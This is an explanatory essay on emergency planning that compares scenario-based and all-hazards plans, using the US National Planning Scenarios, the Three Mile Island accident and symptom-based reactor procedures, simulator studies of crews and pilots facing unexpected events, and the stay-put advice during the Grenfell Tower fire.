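# Planning for specific emergencies and what happens when a different one occurs

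## How emergency plans and public messages are prepared for particular scenarios

Governments, companies and other organisations plan for emergencies so that people know in advance who takes charge, who calls whom, where the ambulances go and what to tell the public. Planners cannot rehearse the real event, so they usually begin with a scenario, an invented account of one emergency that gives its cause, place, timeline and toll. A scenario plan sets out the steps, roles and messages for that emergency. Airports have plans for runway crashes, coastal towns have plans for floods, and companies that develop AI have begun to write similar playbooks.

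The emergency that occurs often differs from the one the plan describes. The plan may still help, or it may lack what responders need, and in some cases following it makes things worse. How well the plan works depends largely on choices planners made years earlier.

### From scenario to plan

The US government's *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) contains 15 scenarios that federal agencies wrote for use by national, state and local authorities. Twelve are attacks: a nuclear detonation, anthrax, plague, a blister agent, toxic industrial chemicals, a nerve agent, a chlorine tank explosion, a radiological device, improvised bombs, contaminated food, foot-and-mouth disease and a cyber attack. The other three are pandemic influenza, a major earthquake and a major hurricane. The emphasis on attacks reflects the period, less than five years after September 11, 2001.

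The drafters wanted the smallest set of credible scenarios that would cover the full range of things responders might have to do. They did not offer the 15 scenarios as a forecast, and they noted that the intelligence agencies knew of no specific plot to carry out any of the attacks described. To keep the set small, they left out some hazards, including nuclear power plant accidents, industrial and transport accidents, and frequent natural disasters. They excluded nuclear plants because federal rules already required detailed emergency planning at every plant, and because planners could not apply a reactor scenario to other sites, such as a chemical works.

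Every scenario follows the same outline, from a description of the event through geography, timeline, weather and assumptions to deaths, damage and long-term illness. In the nuclear scenario, terrorists explode a 10-kiloton device in the business district of a large city, causing hundreds of thousands of casualties. Some 100,000 people seek shelter in safe areas and need decontamination before they enter, officials tell 250,000 to stay indoors as the plume passes, and more than a million leave on their own. The assumptions matter as much as these figures, because a planner who copies the casualty projections without them would be planning for a city where nobody reacts. The computer model behind the projections assumes that nobody in the fallout evacuates or takes shelter for the first 96 hours, because the code could not track people who moved. The drafters add that this is certainly not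 advice.

Planners derive tasks from the scenario. The drafters sorted these into ten "mission areas", such as evacuation and shelter, victim care, and recovery. A detailed scenario can help planners set priorities among the tasks. Working through the nuclear one, the drafters concluded that rescuing people injured by the blast might not save the most lives. More lives would probably depend on deciding whether people in the path of the fallout should leave or stay indoors, telling them, and decontaminating those who had left. A fire chief who had never worked through the scenario could easily assign everyone to rescue.

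In *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management*, McEntire, Boudrot and colleagues advise planners to name the important activities and the people responsible for them, and to let whoever normally holds authority keep it in a disaster. How much more to write down is a matter of judgement. The emergency manager Lucien Canton, quoted in ASIS International's *Are You Prepared for All Hazards?*, wants plans to list responsibilities and include short checklists, and he warns that people may never read a plan as thick as a phone book.

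A plan also needs a trigger, the observation or decision that puts it into effect. This may be a gauge reading, a call from a hospital or an official's judgement that the scenario is occurring. The *National Planning Scenarios* has a separate mission area for this, in which responders detect an incident, estimate its impact and likely course, classify it and notify the government. In a scenario plan, nearly every later step depends on the classification. Symptom-based procedures are meant to reduce that dependence by having operators start from what they observe and restore vital functions whatever the cause.

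A pre-agreed public message is wording that officials draft and approve before an emergency and issue when its scenario occurs. This saves time, because approval from specialists, lawyers and senior officials can take longer than people downwind of a toxic cloud can wait. Drafting early also leaves time to check whether people will understand the message. In *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli (1994) recalls that the US National Weather Service once invited him to discuss why citizens paid too little attention to its warnings. He replied that the problem was the warnings, which were technically correct but meant nothing to most people. The Service eventually changed its approach, in part.

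Quarantelli also held that the same kinds of warning message work for a cyclone, a chemical spill, a tsunami or radioactive fallout. This is plausible for the features that make people believe a warning and act on it, but the instruction has to fit the hazard. Staying indoors protects people under a fallout plume but can kill people on a beach before a tsunami. A pre-agreed message pairs an instruction with a particular hazard. If officials misidentify the hazard, a clear and credible message does more harm than a muddled one because more people obey it.

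The last step is to run exercises. The federal exercise programme was designed around the 15 scenarios. The drafters wanted a common basis because two agencies that each rehearse "a chlorine explosion" with very different casualty figures will reach very different conclusions about what they need to buy. Planners should also use what they learn from exercises to revise the plan. McEntire and colleagues describe a plan as a snapshot that is out of date almost as soon as it is published.

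The scenarios later became less important. They had supported Homeland Security Presidential Directive 8 of 2003, which President Obama replaced in March 2011 with Presidential Policy Directive 8. The preparedness goal that followed that September listed "core capabilities", and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then asked states and cities to identify the threats that mattered to them and measure their capabilities against those. The drafters of 2006 might not have objected much, since they had described their scenarios as a first step towards capabilities that would suit many kinds of event.

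### The all-hazards plan and its annexes

An all-hazards plan is built around the tasks that most emergencies share, rather than around a particular scenario. FEMA's guide for state and local governments, as summarised by ASIS International, bases the plan on functions such as warning, evacuation, communications and management. Separate annexes explain how to apply these functions to particular threats.

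Quarantelli gives the fullest case for putting the general part first. He draws on about four decades of field research, including the studies that the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, began in 1963. The same patterns recurred whatever the cause: ordinary survivors did most of the early search and rescue, the less seriously injured tended to get treatment first, and some hospitals filled up while others stood half used. In *Ten Criteria For Evaluating the Management of Community Disasters* he separates the demands that a hazard creates from those that the response creates, and the latter can be very large. At a fire near Nanticoke in Canada in 1990, researchers counted 346 organisations on the site, and coordinating that many is much the same problem whether a warehouse or a refinery is burning.

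He accepts that disasters differ, but he thinks the differences that matter to a planner are how much warning there is, how fast the event comes on, how long it lasts and how far it spreads. Most earthquakes and explosions give no warning, so they are similar for planning purposes. "Chemical" accidents can involve fire, explosion, asphyxiation or pollution, and have less in common than the label suggests. He also argues that one general plan costs less than many separate ones, brings together more supporters of preparedness, and leaves fewer overlaps and gaps between agencies.

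Quarantelli's findings concern people and organisations, though, and are weaker on technical remedies. In one of his own examples, fire crews learn to reach a burning building fast, but should hold back from a fire involving unidentified chemicals until they know what they face. Crews that keep to their everyday standard can turn a minor chemical accident into a major disaster. Crews need some knowledge of chemicals to avoid this. He accepts the point, and allows special provisions inside a general plan for matters such as radioactive decontamination.

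So planners usually combine a general plan with annexes for particular scenarios. The general plan covers tasks that recur across emergencies, and the annexes cover protective suits, antidotes and steps that would be wrong in other emergencies. The 15 US scenarios also combined the two approaches. Their drafters called them "all-hazards planning scenarios" and searched them for common functions, such as moving quickly in a coordinated way, treating mass casualties and helping displaced residents.

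### Three ways an incident can be unanticipated

"Nobody saw it coming" can describe different failures. The simplest is that nobody had listed the type of event. When the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on re-entry in 2003, emergency managers in Texas and Louisiana had no plan for a disintegrating spacecraft. McEntire and colleagues report that the managers adapted existing plans, departed from them, or invented methods to deal with scattered debris, recover remains and inform the public.

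In other cases, planners had listed the type of emergency, but their plans relied on an assumption that proved false. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, BP had planned to clean up an oil spill at sea with skimmers, which collect oil from the surface. The company had not anticipated a catastrophic failure far below the surface, with oil pouring out of the well. Skimmers could not stop the flow, so engineers had to devise a way to cap the well. In New York, any plan that officials meant to run from the city's emergency operations centre, in 7 World Trade Center, assumed that the centre would be usable. Fire gutted it on September 11, 2001, and officials set up again in a police training facility and later on a Hudson River pier.

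Sometimes an event has been foreseen, but the people who have to respond do not have it in their plan. A town that prepared only from the 15 federal scenarios would have had no plan for reactor accidents or train crashes, although the drafters had named both hazards as omissions. Knowledge can also fail to reach responders within a single organization. In January 2005 a storm named Gudrun felled 75 million cubic metres of trees in Sweden and cut power to 340,000 homes. Eriksson (2010), in *Preparing for Preparedness*, found that responders in one municipality did not use the work of its preparedness group. Some of that work did not fit the storm, but there was also a problem in passing knowledge from planners to responders. The responders instead relied on the way they had managed a flood half a year earlier, which had created some of the same needs, such as getting information out.

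The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Adding scenarios would not have saved New York's operations centre, but asking what each plan assumed might have led the city to prepare a backup. Where someone has already foreseen the problem, the easiest fix is to tell the people on the night shift.

### How much can planning do?

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described a choice between anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, and resilience, which means coping with dangers once they have appeared and learning from them. He thought anticipation was sensible where people understand a danger well and have a safe remedy. He preferred resilience where they are mostly guessing, because money spent on the wrong danger is no longer available for the right one. The *National Planning Scenarios* starts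 from a similar constraint, that nobody can stay fully prepared for everything all the time. It draws the milder conclusion that planners should use a few predictions to decide which flexible capabilities to build.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that describe a capacity their owners do not have. He questioned the purpose of plans, calling them "rhetorical devices designed to convince others of something" in a line that Eriksson quotes. McEntire and colleagues discuss New Orleans alongside this argument. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the city had a very detailed hurricane plan that covered evacuation and sheltering, but it could not carry the plan out. Its failure is some evidence that planning for the right scenario is not enough.

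Brown and Eriksson (2008), in *A plan for (certain) failure*, are less scornful of reassurance, and treat it as one of the things plans do for organisations, policy makers and the public. But reassuring people can conflict with helping responders. A reassuring plan shows everything under control, while responders would benefit from knowing where it is likely to fail, for instance if the telephones go down. Brown and Eriksson propose plans that admit the organisation's weaknesses, and concede that political leaders and planners will find this hard. The profession's habits are another obstacle. Svensson (2024), in *Crisis managers would benefit from a more flexible approach*, reports on work by Edward Deverell and Adrian Ganic, who identified eleven indicators by which crisis managers judge performance. All fell under themes of rationalisation, control, and following routines and plans, so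 a manager who rightly abandoned the plan would be judged poorly.

Eriksson and McConnell (2011) argue in *Contingency planning for crisis management* that good planning does not guarantee a good response, and poor planning does not always lead to a bad one, because planners can anticipate only some of what shapes a response. According to Eriksson's summary of the paper, a response depends on the nature of the crisis, how leaders decide under stress, the institutions they work in, what citizens and volunteers do, and conflicts of interest among those involved. Eriksson and McConnell still think planning is essential, but they ask readers not to expect too much of planners or vilify them too quickly afterwards. The outcome of a single emergency is therefore weak evidence of how good a plan was. To judge a plan, it helps to trace which steps responders took because of it.

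Specific plans still save time and put equipment in place, such as dosimeters, that improvisation cannot supply. The nuclear scenario predicts that many rescuers, with the training and equipment of 2006, would receive very large, perhaps fatal, doses of radiation. McEntire and colleagues rightly present the capping of BP's well as a success for improvisation, but oil flowed for nearly three months while engineers worked out how to do it. A tested cap, kept ready on a quayside, could have stopped the flow sooner.

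Preparing for specific scenarios has also had successes. Fiott, in *Stress Tests*, credits an exercise under General Norman Schwarzkopf with preparing US forces for war with Iraq. He argues that failing to plan in advance usually costs more than planning, but acknowledges that wargames and scenario planning do not always work so well. Boin and Lagadec (2000), in *Preparing for the Future*, count the work on the "Millennium problem", the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the year 2000, as an unexpected success of anticipation. It is hard to tell how much that work achieved, since there would also have been little disruption if the danger had been smaller than people feared.

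Reliable figures would answer some of these questions, but few exist. McEntire and colleagues note that most studies of planning rely on interviews with individual emergency managers or on anecdotes.

### An invented break-even example

Made-up numbers can at least show how the trade-off works. Suppose a specific plan cuts losses by 60% when its own scenario occurs and raises them by 10% when responders apply it to anything else. A generic plan cuts losses by 35% in every emergency. Let *p* be the probability that an emergency, when one comes, is the one in the scenario. The specific plan then cuts losses on average by 0.6*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*), and it equals the generic plan when

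0.6*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.35, which gives *p* = 0.45 / 0.7, or about 64%.

An organisation that could have only one plan should choose a plan for a specific scenario only if it expects that scenario in roughly two emergencies out of three, and few organisations can be that sure. The harm from applying the wrong plan raises this threshold only a little. If the wrong plan did no damage, the threshold would still be about 58%.

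The example omits a lot, most importantly that an organisation can have both plans. If responders always recognise which emergency they are in, they can use the specific plan when it fits and the generic one otherwise. Having both plans is then better than having only the generic one, as long as the specific emergency has some chance of occurring.

| Probability of the planned scenario | Specific plan only | Generic plan only | Both, with perfect recognition |
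|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% more losses | 35% fewer | 37.5% fewer |
| 50% | 25% fewer | 35% fewer | 47.5% fewer |
| 64% | 35% fewer | 35% fewer | 51% fewer |
| 80% | 46% fewer | 35% fewer | 55% fewer |

In the example, all emergencies are also equally bad. If the planned scenario is rare but enormously destructive, like a nuclear detonation, *p* should stand for its share of expected losses rather than of events, which makes a specific plan easier to justify. Writing, equipping and exercising a second plan also costs money, which the percentages don't include.

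The most generous assumption in the table is that responders always recognize which kind of emergency they face. Suppose instead that responders with both plans choose the wrong one in a fraction *e* of emergencies of either kind. The specific plan does 25 percentage points better than the generic one when the scenario occurs, and 45 points worse when it does not. If *p* is the share of emergencies that fit the scenario, the average gain from adding the specific plan is 0.25*p*(1 − *e*) − 0.45*e*(1 − *p*). When the scenario makes up half of all emergencies, adding the plan improves the average result as long as responders choose wrongly less than about 36% of the time. When it makes up one in ten, the limit is about 6%.

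## Three Mile Island and simulator experiments on unexpected events

Early on March 28, 1979, four trained and licensed operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania mistook one emergency for another and did not correct the mistake for hours. Their reactor was losing cooling water, but they thought it had too much and cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it.

The accident persuaded the nuclear industry to adopt symptom-based procedures, which do not depend on a correct diagnosis. Researchers have since used simulators to study how reactor crews respond when those procedures do not cover the situation, and how airline pilots respond when a familiar emergency takes an unfamiliar form.

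President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The commission's account of the first day, which the local watchdog group TMIA has republished as *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, begins with a fairly ordinary fault in some pumps.

### A valve that stayed open

A reactor of this type has two separate water circuits. In the first, pumps push water through the core, where the nuclear fuel heats it, and then through tubes inside steam generators. In the second, water called feedwater boils on the outside of those tubes, and the steam drives a turbine. The water in the first circuit is far above its normal boiling point, so the plant keeps it liquid by holding it at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi). A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of water with a cushion of steam on top, controls this pressure.

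The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer.

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., with the plant at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps began to stop. Two seconds later the safety system shut down the turbine. The steam generators were no longer removing enough heat, so the water in the first circuit heated up and expanded, which raised the pressure. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to lower the pressure, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. The fuel still produced about 6 percent as much heat as before because its radioactive material kept decaying.

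The relief valve should have closed again about 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean the valve had shut. It meant only that the electric power used to open the valve was off. Over the next 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of what the circuit held, mostly through this valve.

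Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps, which poured in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The level in the pressurizer kept climbing. About two and a half minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, turned one pump off and throttled the other to less than a tenth of that flow.

The water level in the pressurizer was rising because the leak was at the top. As steam escaped, the steam cushion there shrank and water from the rest of the circuit took its place. After about five and a half minutes, the pressure had fallen so far that water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed still more water into the pressurizer. The gauge was accurate, but the level it measured no longer indicated how much water surrounded the fuel.

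Over an hour later, the main coolant pumps were shaking badly because they were moving a mixture of steam and water, so the operators switched them off to prevent damage. By about 6:15 a.m. the top of the core was out of the water. At 6:22 the crew stopped the leak by closing a backup valve behind the stuck one, but nobody restored the injection flow for almost another hour. Engineers who inspected the reactor years later found that about half the core had melted.

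The commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the injection pumps alone. Closing the backup valve early would also have kept it minor.

### Why trained operators cut the cooling

Their training had warned them about a different danger, which was letting the pressurizer fill completely. If that happens, the steam cushion disappears and the system "goes solid", which makes the pressure hard to control and can damage equipment. Frederick told the commission that the rising level had convinced him the injection was excessive and the system would soon be solid. He was applying a rule he had learned that was sensible in most circumstances.

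The operators had studied leaks in which pressure and pressurizer level fall together, and the plant's procedure for a loss of coolant described the same pattern. When the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, pressure falls while the level rises. The commission found that the simulator on which the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, trained operators could not reproduce this combination, so they would never have seen it in simulator practice.

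The control room had other clues. The pipe downstream of the relief valve reached 285°F, and one procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the valve, or one near it, had been leaking slightly for some time, and the crew was used to high readings there. An alarm for water in the basement of the reactor building sounded after about ten minutes, among more than a hundred other alarms. Eight minutes in, the operators also discovered that someone had left valves shut on both emergency feedwater lines. The commission thought this had little effect on the outcome, though it distracted the crew at a bad time.

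The commission said the falling pressure and steady temperature should have alerted the crew to a leak. It also blamed the training, the procedures and the control room layout. I think the history of the problem supports that broader conclusion.

Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The level had risen in the same misleading way, and operators had also cut the injection. Davis-Besse was running at low power, and its crew found the valve in about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues that the same error could be very serious elsewhere and urged them to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

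### Conflicting statements and a half-ordered evacuation

Officials outside the plant depended on what the control room believed. Shortly before 11 a.m. on the first day, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relayed the company's assurance that everything was under control and that nobody had detected increased radiation. At the same press conference, a state nuclear engineer said company staff had found a small amount of radioactive iodine. By late afternoon, Scranton told reporters that the company had given them and the state conflicting information.

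The worst confusion came on Friday, March 30. A helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above a plant chimney during a release of gas. Staff at the headquarters of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had just estimated that a release might expose people on the ground to the same dose rate, but they had used a mistaken assumption about the plant's gas tanks. The match was a coincidence, but it seemed to confirm the staff's fears, and an NRC official telephoned the state to recommend evacuation.

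That morning, a county emergency director said on the radio that an evacuation order might be coming. State radiation specialists, who knew where the helicopter had taken its reading, argued against evacuation. After speaking to the NRC's chairman, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised people within ten miles to stay indoors. Around 12:30 p.m., he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and closed schools in the area.

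A later survey for the NRC estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles left, though the governor's advice to leave applied to only a few thousand. Leaving could be a reasonable decision rather than panic. A family with a nine-year-old, for example, had little reason to trust an age limit set at preschool by officials who had changed their advice twice before noon.

The evacuation plans also covered too small an area. The NRC had required planning only for the area within about two miles of the plant, and the surrounding counties had plans reaching five miles. On Friday, county planners began work on a ten-mile evacuation and then a twenty-mile one, which would have involved about 650,000 people and more than a dozen hospitals. They could not just add buses to the five-mile plan, because many places that might have taken in its evacuees were now inside the larger evacuation zone.

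Over the weekend, officials disagreed in public about whether a hydrogen bubble in the reactor could explode. Harold Denton, whom the president had sent as the main federal spokesman, said there was no immediate danger, while a news agency quoted NRC sources in Washington who thought there might be. Engineers then established that the reactor held too little oxygen for an explosion. The commission later judged that radiation doses had been very low and that the main health effect was mental distress. In 1980 the NRC introduced ten-mile planning zones around reactors.

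### From naming the event to checking the functions

To use an event-based procedure, operators first diagnose the event, such as a loss of coolant or a broken steam pipe, and then open the instructions for it. This works well if the instructions cover the event, only one thing has gone wrong, and the instruments show the expected pattern. The accident at Three Mile Island met none of these conditions well.

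After the accident the NRC required plants to reanalyse their emergencies and rewrite the procedures. Engineers identified a small number of critical safety functions, conditions that protect the fuel and keep radioactive material contained, whatever started the trouble. The guidelines for Westinghouse reactors use six, which operators check in this order:

1. **Subcriticality:** the chain reaction has stopped.
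2. **Core cooling:** the water around the fuel is carrying its heat away.
3. **Heat sink:** the steam generators, or something else, can take heat out of the first circuit.
4. **Integrity:** pressure and temperature are not threatening to crack the reactor vessel.
5. **Containment:** the building around the reactor is holding.
6. **Inventory:** the first circuit has the right amount of water.

The chain reaction comes first because a reactor that is still running can produce more heat than the emergency systems can remove. The amount of water comes last, despite the 1979 accident, because a dangerous shortage shows up earlier in the list as a failure of core cooling. The last check therefore mostly catches milder problems.

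For each function, operators answer a few yes-or-no questions about their instruments and arrive at a colour. Red means an immediate threat, and the crew leaves its current procedure to deal with it. If the result is orange, the crew checks the remaining functions in case one is red, then acts. Yellow leaves the crew some discretion, and green means the function is satisfactory. Babcock & Wilcox plants adopted a simpler scheme, in which operators watch whether the water is close to boiling and whether the steam generators are removing too little heat or too much.

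Plants still use event-based instructions. Westinghouse crews work through a diagnosis that leads to a procedure for a leak or a ruptured tube, and they monitor the six functions at the same time. This is a little like an all-hazards plan with annexes, except that the general part can override the specific one.

### The same readings under both procedures

The comparison below shows the difference using rounded readings close to those at Three Mile Island five and a half minutes into the accident. It uses the Westinghouse checks, although the damaged reactor was a Babcock & Wilcox design.

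| Reading | Event-based reasoning in 1979 | Function-based check |
|---|---|---|
| Control rods in, power near zero | The reactor has shut down normally | Subcriticality is green |
| Pressure 1,350 psi and falling | Fits a loss of coolant | Pressure is not stable, so injection continues |
| Water temperature 582°F | No obvious event | Water boils at about 582°F at this pressure, so core cooling is at least yellow |
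| Pressurizer nearly full | Does not fit a loss of coolant; the system may go solid | A high level alone does not justify stopping injection |
| No feedwater, steam generators almost dry | A separate fault, if the crew notices it | Heat sink is red, so the crew works to restore feedwater |
| Relief valve light off | The valve is shut | No conclusion needed yet |

Under the event-based procedure, the high pressurizer level leads the crew to reject the right diagnosis and favor the wrong action. Under the later guidelines, operators may stop emergency injection only when four conditions all hold: the water is safely below boiling, the heat sink is working, the pressure is steady or rising, and the pressurizer has enough water. In this example only the last condition holds, so the crew must leave the pumps on even if they all still believe the valve is shut.

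The comparison favors the newer procedure because the people who wrote the procedure had studied this accident. It also assumes that operators would have seen the core temperatures and believed them. The red threshold for core cooling in the Westinghouse guidelines is 1,200°F, measured where water leaves the core. In 1979 the plant's computer printed question marks for anything above 700°F. When technicians measured the temperatures by hand that morning, some were above 2,000°F, and a supervisor dismissed them as unreliable. Plants later installed better temperature displays and meters showing how close the water was to boiling, but operators could still dismiss a correct reading.

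### Reactor crews beyond their procedures

By the 1990s some people in the industry thought operators mainly needed to read the new procedures and carry them out step by step. Others thought operators still had to understand what was happening. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested the two views for the NRC in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. At each of two plants, up to 11 crews, usually of four or five people, each faced two emergencies in a training simulator. The researchers videotaped the crews, transcribed parts of what they said and analysed 38 cases.

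In one simulated emergency, water from the reactor leaked into a separate low-pressure cooling system. That system's relief valve emptied into a tank inside the reactor building, and the tank eventually burst and set off radiation alarms there. The first symptoms therefore looked like a simple leak inside the building, and the researchers timed the faults so that the procedures led crews to the instructions for that kind of leak.

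At the first plant, the procedure required crews to find and isolate the leak but gave no instructions for doing so. The second plant had instructions for the correct type of leak, but the procedure's links did not always lead crews to them. Crews who did reach the instructions found that they did not cover a further leak into a third system. Most crews used diagrams and alarm printouts to work out where the water was going, then tried to shut it off. Meanwhile, they had to keep working through the official steps to reach the procedure for cooling the plant down.

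The other emergency was a complete loss of feedwater. The relief valve on the pressurizer leaked although the panel showed it closed, much as at Three Mile Island. The crews' efforts to restore cooling would also have lowered the pressure, so they could explain away much of the evidence for a leak, but most crews still found it.

Crews did less well when the procedures left them a choice. At the first plant, a caution note allowed crews to start emergency injection if conditions "degraded". Starting it would counter the leak but might delay restoring the heat sink. Most crews did not realise they had this discretion, and few showed signs of weighing the two risks. The majority let conditions worsen until the procedure gave a clearer instruction.

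At the second plant, crews restored the feedwater and then had to return to an earlier procedure with steps that would have cut it off again. Most crews saw the problem and skipped those steps. The procedure's background document stated that this could happen and that operators would need to use judgement. But two crews misjudged the symptoms of a leak, attributing them to cooling, and decided not to start injection.

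Roth and colleagues concluded that the procedures had greatly reduced the need for operators to work out a diagnosis and a response in real time, but had not removed it. The results support this. A symptom can have two causes that call for different actions, and two functions can need opposite treatment. A procedure can also keep a crew repeating the same steps, which some of these crews noticed and stopped doing. More instructions would help in the cases someone has thought of, but the extra branches would make it easier for crews to lose their place.

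Following procedures also takes up attention. In an earlier and much smaller exercise, the same research programme compared pairs of instructors with a computer model of an operator's reasoning. The model detected disturbances sooner. The instructors were busy following procedures, and did most of their thinking about the wider situation when the steps became less demanding.

In every version of the two emergencies, at least one crew, or roughly one in ten, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and responding properly. This fraction doesn't measure how often reactor crews fail in general, because the researchers designed the events to be difficult and both utilities had volunteered. Even for these particular events the estimate is imprecise, since one failure among ten crews is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The small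 sample is much better evidence that procedures can have gaps of this kind, because a single crew left without adequate guidance is enough to show that.

### Pilots who know what is coming

Airline pilots often rehearse emergencies, but they usually know which one is next. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams examined how knowing this affects pilots' skills. The study followed a series of fatal crashes in which pilots had not applied what they had learned in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

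Casner and his colleagues put 18 airline pilots in a simulator and gave them three emergencies that pilots must practise regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced these emergencies both as presented in training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

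Because each pilot flew both versions, differences in skill between pilots cannot explain the result. It suggests that routine training gives people plenty of practice in responding to an emergency but little in recognising one. Recognition was also the weak point at Three Mile Island, where the operators knew how to respond to a loss of coolant but did not realise they had one. A Dutch group later found that 20 airline pilots also handled stalls worse when they were not expecting them.

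In 2018 the Dutch researchers tested a remedy on another 20 airline pilots, using a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type most airline pilots rarely fly. All 20 practised the same kinds of engine and rudder failure in 14 short runs, about half an hour in total. Ten knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and repeated near-identical runs in blocks. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and for them the researchers mixed the failures and varied details such as timing and wind.

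The varied group took longer to identify most of the faults during practice. In a surprise test afterwards, one engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later in the flight the rudder lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots the pilots could no longer hold the aircraft level against the uneven thrust, so they had to keep their speed up or use little throttle on the way down. Nobody had shown either group how to land in this condition.

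Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, against two of ten in the predictable group. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air, and three responded to the roll by adding throttle, which made the aircraft roll more. The varied group also found the situation easier to understand. With so few pilots, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and a rough 95 percent interval for the difference in landing rates is about 27 to 87 percentage points. But chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 180 experiments.

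The experiment also included a second surprise, a speed indicator that slowly drifted away from the true speed. This fault was unrelated to the failures the pilots had practised, and the two groups handled it about equally well. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, well enough to use that knowledge in a new situation, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

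The researchers tested the pilots soon after the practice, so it is not clear how long the benefit lasts. They changed unpredictability and variety together, so it is impossible to tell which of them helped. They also moved three pilots with relevant experience into the predictable group to balance the two groups, although this should, if anything, have narrowed the gap between them. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) reviewed work in this area for the US Federal Aviation Administration, but no larger repeat of the 2018 experiment seems to have appeared.

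## Grenfell Tower and the advice to stay put

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in west London. Early on 14 June 2017 a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen spread to the outside of the building, climbed to the top and killed 72 people. Until 02.47, nearly two hours after the first emergency call, the official advice to residents was to stay in their flats unless fire, heat or smoke was affecting them directly.

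Staying put was the standard advice for British tower blocks, and it had usually been right. The operators at Three Mile Island had also followed a rule that was usually right, but they were a few trained people in one room who could drop it as soon as they saw the mistake. The stay-put advice was given to the public, so withdrawing it meant reaching hundreds of people in their flats in the middle of the night.

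### Why tower blocks had the rule

Designers divide a British tower block into fire-resisting compartments, usually one per flat. The walls, floor, ceiling and front door should contain a fire long enough for firefighters to put it out. Engineers call this compartmentation. When it works, a fire on the fourth floor does not threaten a family on the fifteenth, who are safer at home than on a staircase where there may be smoke and firefighters will be working.

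The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 report volume 1*, by its chairman, the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, traces the advice to stay put to the post-war years. A 1962 code of practice no longer required designers to assume that a fire meant emptying the building. By 1971, when architects were designing Grenfell, the code's drafters expected people in flats neighbouring a fire to be safe where they were. They still wanted escape routes that anyone could use without help, but they allowed a tower to have only one staircase.

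The rule is also why blocks like Grenfell normally had no general fire alarm. Nobody expected to empty them, and an alarm might send people out of safe flats into smoke. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, accepted the risk in its guidance for building owners because compartmentation very rarely failed on a large scale.

Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who gave expert evidence to the inquiry, stressed that the advice to stay put was sound only if the building's fire doors, lobbies and protected staircase had been properly installed and still worked.

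### How the fire got round the walls

Between 2012 and 2016, contractors covered the tower in insulation and aluminium panels. On the floors that burned, each panel had 3 millimetres of polyethylene between two half-millimetre sheets of aluminium. Polyethylene is a plastic that melts at about 130°C, ignites at about 377°C and can flow and drip while it burns.

The fire bypassed the concrete floors between the flats by spreading from the kitchen to the panels outside, where it climbed the building and could enter other flats. Planners had certainly thought of fires in tower blocks, but this incident was unanticipated because their assumption that a fire would stay in the flat where it started failed. A family on the fifteenth floor could now be in as much danger as the people next door to the kitchen, and had further to walk to get out.

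### From the first call to 02.47

Most of the times below come from the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00.54 | Behailu Kebede, who lives in Flat 16, reports a fire in his kitchen |
| 01.09 | The fire has broken out of the kitchen and into the cladding; firefighters start to search the flat |
| 01.13 | The fire reaches the fifth floor |
| 01.26 | It reaches the top of the building |
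| 01.29 | The commander asks for 20 fire engines, and two minutes later for 25 |
| 01.30 | About 20 flats are involved; 112 people have left the tower |
| 02.35 | The control room decides to tell callers to get out |
| 02.44 | Assistant Commissioner Andrew Roe takes command |
| 02.47 | The brigade withdraws the advice to stay put |

The first commander, Michael Dowden, had come to what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, and his crews put out the flames in the kitchen. Moore-Bick thought they could hardly have been quicker, but the fire had spread beyond the kitchen before they could reach it.

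By 01.30 anyone outside could see flames up the whole east face. Conditions inside were harder to judge. Smoke had filled or was beginning to affect lobbies as high as the top floor, and the best evidence of this was reaching the London Fire Brigade's control room, several miles away in Stratford. The control room had taken 29 calls about the fire, including 12 from residents on various floors up to the top. At least two of those residents had said they were trapped.

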